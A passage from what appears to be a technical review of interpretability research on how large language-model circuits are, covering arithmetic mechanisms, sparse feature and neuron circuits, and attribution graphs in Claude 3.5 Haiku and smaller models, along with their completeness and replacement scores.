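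High accuracy does not guarantee a small circuit either. In expressions such as 6 + 2 × 5, Qwen3-8B always identified the product as the part to calculate first, but the circuit for this task scored only 0.57. A person would have to make that choice before doing the arithmetic. In the model, however, the arithmetic circuit scored 0.36 on choosing the product, and the circuit for choosing the product scored 0.24 on arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the model may have no separate parsing step and may work on several terms at once.

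The three Qwen3 models also give some evidence on scale. With 2.5% of the edges, the arithmetic circuits had a faithfulness score of 0.61 in the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models and 0.60 in the 8-billion-parameter model. By the edge formula, that is about 7,900 edges in the smallest model and over six times as many, 50,600, in the largest. Accuracy on arithmetic rose only from 82.2% to 90.8%. For naming categories, circuits with the same fraction of edges scored 0.55 in the smallest model and 0.94 in the largest, but the smallest model answered only 29.6% of those questions correctly.

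### A preprint that varies task and scale together

Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, report circuit sizes for several tasks in models of up to 70 billion parameters, a range no other study here matches. The circuits' nodes are dictionary features. The method groups related features into clusters, and a second neural network then predicts which clusters and features belong to the circuit. They measure success by the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's accuracy.

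| Model | Task | Nodes | Accuracy preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | Modular arithmetic | 156 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Factual questions | 234 | 0.88 |
| Pythia-2.8B | WinoGrande | 423 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-2.8B | HellaSwag | 612 | 0.76 |
| GPT-2 Small | Modular arithmetic | 49 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Modular arithmetic | 124 | 0.91 |
| Llama-7B | Modular arithmetic | 198 | 0.87 |
| Llama-70B | Modular arithmetic | 347 | 0.82 |

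The arithmetic task is to add two numbers below 113 and give the remainder after division by 113. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two candidates a sentence refers to, and in HellaSwag it chooses the most plausible of four continuations. The tasks differ in the variety of their inputs, the knowledge they need and the reasoning they take, so even reliable results could not show which of these differences affects circuit size.

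Larger circuits preserve less accuracy, both across tasks and across models. If every circuit had to preserve 90% of accuracy, the larger ones would presumably need more nodes, and the gaps in size would widen. Uddin and colleagues count a circuit as sufficient only above 0.9, and all four of their Pythia-2.8B circuits fall short.

The measure also doesn't correct for guessing. If a full model had 60% accuracy on WinoGrande's two-way questions, a circuit that guessed at random would get about 50% and so preserve 0.83 of the model's accuracy, which is the figure reported for Pythia-2.8B. The paper doesn't give the full models' accuracies, so readers cannot tell how much of the score is due to chance, or whether GPT-2 Small can do arithmetic modulo 113 at all.

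Other details are hard to believe. Uddin and colleagues report that an exhaustive search in GPT-2 Small took four hours and found a circuit of 47 nodes. The dictionary has 6,144 features, and even sets of three can be chosen in about 38.6 billion ways. Uddin and colleagues say that the hierarchy makes the search efficient, but in their own results, removing it cuts the running time by 70%. They also report that ACDC ran out of memory on Pythia-1.4B, but Bayat Makou and colleagues ran it on that model, using a graph of heads and MLP blocks.

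The method does not model attention, which both arithmetic and WinoGrande need in order to combine information from different positions. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their dictionaries do not capture 15% to 20% of the variance in activations. The code is available only on request. The circuits are larger for harder tasks, as expected, but until someone reproduces these results they add little to the other evidence.

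### The same tasks in three models of similar size

Xu held scale roughly constant and varied both the task and the model family, using Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The four tasks were IOI, greater-than, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and variable binding, in which the prompt says where two people live and the model has to recall the city of one of them. All four require the model to combine information from the prompt, though continuing a sequence also draws on stored knowledge.

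Which task was harder depended on the model. Pythia-1B gave the right answer as its top prediction on 90.4% of IOI prompts and 49.0% of variable binding prompts. OLMoE showed the reverse, with 58.6% on IOI and 91.0% on variable binding. Part of the reversal comes from scoring only the top prediction, since OLMoE nearly always ranked the right name above the wrong one but often ranked a word that was not a name above both.

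As in the induction study, Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, but often took the top five. This fixes the number of heads in advance, so the study does not measure circuit size. It does show how differently models can perform the same task. All three models got 99.6% of greater-than prompts right. Removing the five heads that attended most selectively to the start year lowered accuracy by 69 percentage points in Pythia-1B, 5 in OLMoE and less than 1 in OLMo. The removal did shrink the difference between OLMo's logits for later and earlier years, so the heads affected its output even though accuracy barely changed.

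On IOI, removing the previous token heads lowered Pythia-1B's accuracy by 82 points but raised accuracy in the other two models. No two of the 12 combinations of task and model depended to a similar degree on the same type of head. If circuit size varies this much, a difference in size between two tasks in one model may not hold in another.

In Pythia-1B, removing five heads chosen for variable binding raised accuracy on one task from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of the five attend mainly to the start of the text, and Xu suggests that their output interferes with the computation. These heads, like the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small, enlarge any circuit that has to reproduce the model's behaviour.

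### Why simple addition takes so many components

Addition has a short, well-known algorithm, and its circuit may look small when counted in attention heads and MLP blocks. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama 3 8B. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where the MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer. One such circuit for all four basic operations had a faithfulness of 0.96.

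Inside the MLP blocks, Nikankin and colleagues found that they could keep high faithfulness with only 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, but this still adds up to 3,200 neurons across 16 layers for each arithmetic operation. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to an operand within some range, or to properties such as whether the numbers are odd. For 226 − 68, many neurons with different patterns each raise the logit of 158 slightly, and together they put it ahead of the other numbers, although no single pattern identifies it as the answer.

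Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. Their automated procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one heuristic. The labels are approximate, because a match required only 60% overlap between the prompts that activate a neuron and the prompts that fit the heuristic. Ablating the neurons for one heuristic reduced accuracy on the prompts that fit it, which is better evidence that the model uses these heuristics.

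About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. With 3,200 important neurons per operation, that is about 1,440 unique neurons each, or 5,760 for all four. Each operation shares its other 1,760 neurons with at least one other operation, which adds between 1,760 and 3,520 distinct neurons. A circuit for all four operations would therefore have roughly 7,500 to 9,300 neurons, over twice as many as a circuit for one. Here more varied inputs enlarge the circuit, but only in its number of neurons.

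Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, followed a single sum, 36 + 59, through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They used dictionary features in place of neurons and traced how each feature contributed to later ones. The model reaches the answer by two main routes that run in parallel:

1. Some features represent the last digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9. A lookup feature for this pair of digits then activates features for a sum ending in 5.
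2. Other features represent the approximate size of each number. Through their own lookup features, these lead to a sum of about 92.
3. The two results combine. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which the model outputs.

Neither route has to find the exact answer. The first ignores the tens digit, and the second can be off by several units.

To test this account, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activation of each group of features and measured the effect on the rest. Reversing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit route but left the size estimate mostly intact. The model answered 98, as one would expect if it had added 9 to itself in the last column and kept the original tens digit. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Reversing the approximate-size features disrupted the size estimate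 but did not affect the last digit.

The lookup features are necessary because of a limit on what one feature can detect. A feature is active when a sum of contributions from its inputs exceeds a threshold. If p(a, b) is that sum for the numbers a and b, then

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

because both sides add up the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" would need both terms on the left to exceed the threshold. At least one term on the right would then exceed it as well, and the feature would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs an intermediate stage that recognises particular combinations of inputs before it can represent their sum.

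A person adding in columns uses the same memorised table of digit sums for every column. A transformer, however, runs each layer only once before it outputs a token, so to repeat a step it needs another set of components in a later layer. An algorithm that is short because it repeats one step can therefore become long when a network carries it out in a single pass.

For a smaller 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues list 2,931 features prominent on two-digit addition, meaning that they were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They did not test whether these features could do the task alone, so the count is not the size of a minimal circuit. Some features may only mark the prompt as a maths problem, and a single sum uses only a fraction of the list. Still, the count helps to place the mechanism between a table with a separate entry for every sum, which would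 need 5,050 entries even if it ignored the order of the numbers, and column addition, which needs 55 digit sums and a rule for carrying.

The list of features may make the mechanism look more complicated than it is. Ameisen and colleagues note that their features may not be the most compact way to divide up the computation. They cite Kantamneni and Tegmark, who describe a model's representation of numbers using magnitude and a few repeating patterns, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only this information preserved much of the model's performance. Many separate features might therefore be parts of a few regular patterns that a handful of formulas could describe. But some important features, such as those for numbers beginning with 95, do not fit this description.

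Training may also favour long mechanisms, because each heuristic can improve some predictions without the others, and ordinary training does not directly penalise the number of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues found that the heuristics developed gradually, and that ablating a few of those relevant to a prompt sharply reduced accuracy throughout training. They consider a separate, hidden algorithm unlikely. *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng et al.) reaches a similar conclusion about multiplication. Models first learn shortcuts that use few of the input tokens, and later add patterns that combine more of them.

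The length of the algorithm a person would use is therefore a poor guide to the size of a network's mechanism. CodeLlama-13B evaluates nested Boolean expressions with a circuit of about a thousand edges, but these expressions have only two possible answers, "True" and "False". Sums of two numbers below 100 have 199 possible answers, and the model needs a combination of features that distinguishes each answer from nearby ones. The number of steps may matter less than the number of cases a network handles separately, which depends on both the task and what the network learned.

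## Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku and smaller models

An attention head or MLP block does many unrelated jobs, so naming one in a circuit does not explain which of its jobs matters for the task. Single neurons are smaller units, but many also respond to unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train dictionaries whose features more often correspond to one recognisable concept, and build circuits from those features.

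Using dictionary features as nodes, instead of attention heads and MLP blocks, greatly increases the number of candidate nodes. Pythia-70M has 54 heads and MLP blocks in total, but the dictionaries trained on it contain about 590,000 features. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million. Only a few of these features are active at each token, but a circuit can still have more feature nodes than the whole model has heads and blocks.

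### Feature circuits in Pythia-70M

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, one for each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. An autoencoder splits an activation vector x into

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active the feature is (zero for most features), and b is a constant. The error ε is the part of the activation that the features don't reconstruct, which was 1% to 15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues treated each error as its own node, so that the parts add up to the model's exact activation.

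They then estimated how much each node affects the output, averaging gradients much as EAP-IG does, and kept the nodes above a threshold. They tested the method on subject–verb agreement, including sentences that start like "The secretaries near the cars", where another noun separates the subject from the verb. On average, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. When they used neurons instead of features, they needed about 1,500 to account for half of the performance.

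The comparison favours features, because an error node holds a whole vector while a neuron holds a single number. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and tested the circuits without error nodes. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those in the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. The count of 100 therefore depends on error nodes that nobody can interpret. It also leaves out the earliest layers, because faithfulness was measured only from layer 2 onwards. The earliest features respond to particular words, and the test sentences used different words.

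A circuit small enough to read can be much less faithful. For subject-verb agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like"), Marks and colleagues set a high threshold to keep the number of nodes manageable. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. It still suggested that some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and others carry that information past the end of the clause.

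Circuits can also contain features unrelated to the intended task. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The researchers found a circuit of 67 features and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, for example because these features promoted words associated with women. The circuit's size therefore mostly reflected a shortcut in the training data. Ablating the 55 features raised accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5% on a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

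### Circuits of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of features. Its disagreement with earlier work comes partly from how it defines a neuron. An MLP block expands its input into a larger hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function there, and compresses the result into its output. Earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of this output as neurons. Arora and colleagues used the hidden units, which are more natural candidates for meaningful units because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

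On the same agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates at similar faithfulness. This difference is much larger than the effect of model size in the Pythia suite.

When Arora and colleagues scored neurons with integrated gradients, the resulting circuits were still somewhat larger than feature circuits. Switching to relevance patching (RelP) eliminated the difference. A circuit of about 200 neurons was then almost perfectly faithful, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the model's ability to do the task. Neuron circuits also need no error nodes, because an MLP block's neurons together produce its output exactly.

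Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 most important neurons and needed about 100,000 edges between them to exceed 80% faithfulness. A circuit with relatively few neurons can therefore still have far too many edges to follow as a graph.

Circuits with similar numbers of units can also need explanations of different lengths, since some units take longer to describe than others. Crowdworkers in the study by Marks and colleagues rated features as significantly more interpretable than neurons, but those neurons were output coordinates rather than hidden units. Arora and colleagues used automatic descriptions of the hidden units, and concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), automates the grouping and description of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 32B.

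### Building an attribution graph

Sparse autoencoders describe the activations at one point in a model but not the computation that produced them. A transcoder imitates the computation by taking an MLP block's input and predicting its output. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted MLP output at layer l is

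ŷₗ = Σ Wₖ→ₗ aₖ, summed over all layers k ≤ l

where aₖ holds the activations of the features in layer k, and Wₖ→ₗ converts them into a contribution to layer l. Training reduces the difference between the predicted and actual outputs, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

Replacing all the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model, but small errors build up as it runs. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded tokens that were very easy to predict. Ameisen and colleagues therefore corrected the replacement model separately for each prompt. They added the missing part of each MLP output back as a constant, and fixed the attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalise each component's input at their values in the original model. The corrected version, called a local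 replacement model, exactly matches the original's outputs on that prompt.

Fixing these quantities makes the connections between features linear. With its attention pattern fixed, a head only moves information between positions and applies a linear map to it. The total input to a feature t is then a simple sum,

hₜ = Σ aₛwₛ→ₜ

over the earlier nodes s. Each term is an edge, equal to the activation of the source times the strength of its connection to t. That strength combines all the routes from s to t through the heads and the residual stream, so heads are part of the edges in these graphs and are no longer nodes.

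An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the features active at each position, the errors, and the likely next tokens. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming edges, because nothing in the graph explains its value.

### Influence, replacement and completeness

To find the important nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that each node's inputs add up to 1. They put the results in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. An entry of A² then gives the total strength of all two-step paths between two nodes, where a path's strength is the product of its edges. Adding paths of every length gives the influence matrix

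B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms because the graph has no loops. A node's influence is its entry in the output's row of B, averaged by probability if there are several possible outputs. Because the edges are absolute values, a feature that opposes the answer can have as much influence as one that supports it.

Ameisen and colleagues checked these influence values by ablating features on 20 prompts. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, so predicted influence is a reasonable but imperfect guide to which features matter.

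Two scores summarise how much of the computation passes through nodes other than errors. The replacement score is the share of path strength from input to output that avoids error nodes. The completeness score looks at each node separately, takes the share of its input that does not come from errors, and averages these shares weighted by the node's influence:

completeness = Σ iₜ(1 − eₜ) ÷ Σ iₜ

Here eₜ is the share of node t's input that comes from errors, and iₜ is the node's influence. The output is given a weight of 1. The sums cover the nodes that receive inputs. This score is unrelated to the completeness test that Wang and colleagues used for the IOI circuit.

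A toy graph shows how the scores differ. It has one token, one error node, one feature f and one output. The feature takes 0.8 of its input from the token and 0.2 from the error. The output takes 0.7 from f, 0.1 from the token and 0.2 from the error. The token reaches the output both directly and through f, so

replacement = 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66

The remaining 0.34 starts at the error node. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and f has a weight of 0.7. Each takes 0.8 of its input from something other than the error, so

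completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (1 + 0.7) = 0.80

The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. In a chain of n steps where each node takes 20% of its input from errors, completeness is always 0.80 but replacement is 0.8ⁿ, or 0.33 after five steps. A longer computation can therefore have a lower replacement score even if the dictionary does equally well at every step.

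This probably explains much of the advantage of cross-layer transcoders over transcoders trained separately for each layer. In a pair of example graphs from Ameisen and colleagues, the cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. On another prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. The chain calculation gives 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the reported replacement scores. This agreement is only suggestive, because the path lengths and scores come from different prompts.

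Cross-layer transcoders shorten paths by merging repeated steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length 7 consisting only of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In place of this path, the cross-layer graph had only features in the first layer. The smaller graph is easier to read but may hide steps that the model performs. It also could not show the features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, as they did in the per-layer graph.

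### Pruning and graph size

On average, 235 features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's 30-million-feature dictionary are active per token. A ten-token prompt would have about 2,350 active features and up to 2.8 million edges between them. Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can produce millions of edges. Doubling the prompt length roughly doubles the number of nodes and quadruples the number of possible edges.

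They prune each graph in two stages:

1. Rank the nodes by influence and keep the highest-ranked ones until they account for 80% of the total.
2. Recalculate the influence of the remaining nodes. Score each edge by its share of the target's input multiplied by the target's influence, and keep the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total.

Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and leaves about one edge in 500. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues count a pruned node as an error when they recalculate the scores. Pruning f from the toy graph would leave only the token's direct edge, and both scores would fall to 0.1.

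The threshold greatly affects graph size. Ameisen and colleagues give four versions of the graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness | Gain per ten extra nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 | – |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 | 0.043 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 | 0.016 |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | 0.004 |

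The last column is calculated from the other figures. Each increase in completeness takes more nodes than the one before, and there is no clear point at which to stop. Ameisen and colleagues describe their default thresholds as arbitrary, chosen to keep the important paths while making the graph manageable. The default graph here has 55 nodes, but keeping 95% of the influence would produce a graph more than four times as large for the same prompt and model.

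Pruned size also depends on how evenly influence is spread across nodes. *DifFRACT* (2026) pruned graphs from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, keeping enough nodes to account for 80% of the influence. Graphs for features in the text-processing part of the model were smaller than those for features in the image-processing part before pruning, but larger afterward. A few nodes held most of the influence in the image graphs, so fewer were needed to reach 80%. One pruned graph may therefore be larger than another because its influence is spread more evenly, even if its full graph has fewer nodes.

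These graphs do not provide a clean comparison between models of different sizes. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model has 88 active features per token, compared with 235 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These counts depend on the sparsity penalty, which Ameisen and colleagues adjusted to produce graphs they could interpret, so the difference does not by itself show that the more capable model uses more features at once. The Haiku dictionary also reconstructs its model less accurately, so matching the accuracy of the smaller model's dictionary might take even more active features.

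Dictionary size also matters. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the word appears. Features became more specific as the dictionary grew, so covering all twelve prompts could take more features with a larger dictionary, even though the model is the same.

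### Supernodes and the Dallas–Austin example

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised this answer, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas.

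To make the graph readable, they grouped features with related meanings and similar roles into supernodes. The diagram for this prompt has only a handful of supernodes, which represent the words "capital" and "state", the places Dallas and Texas, and the outputs of saying a capital and saying Austin. The main path goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The features for "capital" promote those for saying the name of a capital.

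Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing features in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for saying a capital mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for saying a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals. They also replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

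These results are good evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state. In the graph, however, some Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly, so the two-step reasoning runs alongside something closer to a memorised association. One late feature makes "Austin" less likely in contexts where it is the probable next word. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate confidence, much as Wang and colleagues suggested of the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small.

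The grouping depends on what matters for the prompt. In another acronym example, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues treated them as one supernode because only the initial D matters for the acronym. They tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groups they needed, so they grouped features by hand.

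The number of supernodes is a poor measure of circuit size because the diagrams deliberately leave out parts the model needs, including many features whose role is obvious, such as recognising that a prompt is about numbers. Partly because of these omissions, Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how well the features in a diagram explain the model's behaviour on their own, so the diagrams have no faithfulness or completeness scores. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that describing the mechanisms faithfully would apparently require "an overwhelmingly large causal graph", and report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

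Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas example with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. After excluding 12 neurons by hand, they kept the 257 whose contribution was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. They then chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that match the supernodes for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. The size of the mechanism could be given as 257, 23 or 6. Only the 257 comes mainly from a fixed rule, and it would change with the 0.5% threshold.

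A diagram's completeness score can also differ from that of the full graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a method for forming supernodes automatically. It uses scores from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs. In these scores, only features that belong to a group count as explained, so ungrouped features lower the score even if they are interpretable. A graph can therefore have a completeness of 0.80 under Ameisen and colleagues' definition, while a diagram of its main supernodes scores much lower.

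### Why these counts cannot be compared with 26 heads

The IOI circuit has 26 attention heads, while a pruned attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes for a single prompt. A graph for all the IOI sentences would probably have many more, because the important neurons and features change from one example to the next, as Li and Subramani found. The larger counts do not show that the newer models compute their answers in a more complicated way.

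A single attention head can also do more than a single feature. One name mover head can copy thousands of different names, and the IOI circuit counts it once, whereas a feature may respond only to one name or one kind of sentence. An attribution graph also counts the same feature separately at each token position where it is active. Circuits made of heads have fewer units partly because they don't explain everything each head does.

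Most importantly, the attribution graphs omit much of what the IOI circuit explains. Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns, so their graphs cannot show how the S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers. On an IOI sentence, a graph could show information passing from "Mary" to the output, but not why the model read from "Mary" instead of "John". Half of the IOI circuit would be largely invisible, because 13 of its 26 heads are S-inhibition heads or supply information to them. Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku when the model continued "Aunt" with "Sally" after an earlier mention of Aunt Sally. The graph traced the answer back to the earlier "Sally" but did not show that the model had found it by matching the word "Aunt".

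A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same sentences in the same model and include the computation that determines the attention patterns. Including this computation would probably make the attribution graph larger. Ameisen and colleagues note that attention depends on pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position. The number of possible interactions therefore grows with the square of the number of features.

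### Graphs for open-weight models

Anthropic (2025) released a library in May 2025 for building attribution graphs on models with public weights, along with an interface on Neuronpedia. Training the dictionaries can still take a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours to train on one H100 GPU, and one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours. Neuron graphs don't require this training, which may be one reason that *ADAG* could include a 32-billion-parameter model.

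To handle longer texts, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses features that describe a whole turn of a conversation, in addition to features for individual tokens. On 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, the turn-level features had better replacement and completeness scores than token-level features summed over each turn, even though the combined dictionary reconstructed activations slightly less accurately at the token level. These graphs can cover a long conversation with fewer nodes, but each node summarises many tokens, so their node counts are not directly comparable with those of token-level graphs.

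### Graphs of correct and incorrect answers

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, studied success without changing model size by comparing correct and incorrect answers from the same model. They built attribution graphs for Llama 3 8B Instruct on three sets of questions that require combining facts from several retrieved passages, with 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each set.

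In the graphs for correct answers, the longest paths had more steps and the nodes had more edges on average. Incorrect answers depended more on a single central node, as measured by PageRank. Correct answers made more use of the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18 of the model's 32, while incorrect ones relied more on early layers. Guo and colleagues found similar differences in Qwen3 8B.

These results do not show that correct answers have larger circuits. Guo and colleagues merged features by token position, so their nodes are not individual features, and they measured the shape of each graph rather than its total size. Within each set, the model presumably answered easier questions correctly more often, so the graphs could reflect differences in the questions or passages as well as in the quality of the reasoning. Guo and colleagues also reduced errors by intervening in the model to strengthen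 the question's influence on how it used the passages. This supports their account of why answers fail, but they did not test whether adding nodes or edges to a computation improves it.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) does use node counts to detect errors in a model's written reasoning, along with other graph statistics such as density, the influence of error nodes, and the length of the shortest path from the prompt to the answer. The paper hypothesises that a graph with few edges and disconnected parts may indicate a failed computation, which fits the pattern that Guo and colleagues found. A classifier can use such differences even if graph size has no consistent relationship with ability, because it only has to separate right from wrong answers for one model on one kind of problem.

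## What attribution graphs leave unexplained

An attribution graph with hundreds of nodes only partly explains how a model produced one output. If the gaps mostly reflect weak tools, better ones might give complete graphs of about the same size or smaller. If the model does much more than the features capture, a full account would be larger than any graph published so far.

### Omissions that the scores miss

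Errors and pruned features lower a graph's completeness and replacement scores. With Ameisen and colleagues' default settings, pruning reduces the explained behaviour by about a fifth.

Other omissions do not affect either score, so a graph could score 1 on both and still miss the main part of a computation. The largest omission is how the model computes its attention patterns, because the graphs take those patterns as given.

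A graph also contains only features that are active on the prompt, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default in conversations with a user. Features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher has to know what switched off the "can't answer" features, but the switched-off features have no node in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Without such a pair, a researcher would have to find the relevant feature among tens of millions of inactive ones.

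Finally, the labels in an attribution graph tend to be less specific than the features they describe. Researchers usually choose a label by looking at texts that activate the feature. On two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels against all 10,000 sums, and they found numerous mistakes. For example, they had labeled a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. They expect labels to be worse in areas such as refusals, where nobody can list every possible input. The completeness score counts a feature as explained even if its label is wrong.

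### How large the errors are

Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes for two models. The table describes the largest for each.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Training tokens for the dictionary | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
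| Training text for the dictionary | pretraining | pretraining and fine-tuning |
| Sparsity penalty in larger dictionaries | the same | higher |

An 11.5% error has a large effect when it occurs in every layer, which helps explain why the full replacement model matched the 18-layer model's next token only 50% of the time. The test used tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the 50% figure does not apply to ordinary text, which includes many easier tokens.

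These errors remain in the graphs as unexplained constants. In the example graph with a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, the errors supplied about a fifth of the input to the influential nodes and 39% of the path strength reaching the output.

Replacement scores from different studies are hard to compare. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These scores are higher than those of the example graph, although the dictionaries left 20% to 30% of the variance unexplained. Easier prompts could be one reason, since the library's example prompt asks for the opposite of "large".

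A dictionary can also score better simply by activating more features per token. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four transcoder designs, and the one with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score. It had 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for the best design, so it had more paths that avoided error nodes. The best design scored 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness.

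A graph that includes every MLP neuron has no reconstruction error. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that such a graph has a replacement score of 1.0. The amount a graph leaves unexplained therefore depends on how many nodes the researcher will accept, and a comparison between models has to hold either the number of nodes or the unexplained amount fixed.

### Whether the remainder grows with scale

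The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku is three times as large as the one for the 18-layer model and uses 2.7 times as many features per token, yet its error is nearly twice as high. We would expect this if a more capable model did more computation for each token.

The dictionaries differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not establish this. Haiku's dictionary had to cover conversations as well as pretraining text, which may be harder to reconstruct. The count of 235 active features is also partly a design choice, because Ameisen and colleagues kept it in the low hundreds by raising the sparsity penalty as the dictionary grew.

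Depth could also explain some of the difference. The count of active features covers all layers, so a deeper model will have more even if each layer has the same number. The dictionary for the 18-layer model has 17 layers, because the model's first layer has no MLP block, and 88 features over 17 layers is about 5.2 per layer. At that rate, a 45-layer model would have about 235.

The 18-layer model and the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku seem to add two-digit numbers in similar ways. The 18-layer model gets 98.6% of the sums right, and Haiku gets all of them. Ameisen and colleagues found similar families of addition features in both, but those in the smaller model were less precise. Haiku's greater accuracy here seems to come from more precise features, which need not make the graph larger.

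A better test would use models trained on the same text, adjust each dictionary until the errors were equal, and then compare the number of active features. The *CLT-Forge* results come closest in one respect, since the same library gave similar scores for GPT-2 and the larger Llama model. But the reported ranges are too broad to rule out moderate growth.

### A refusal that the graph cannot trace

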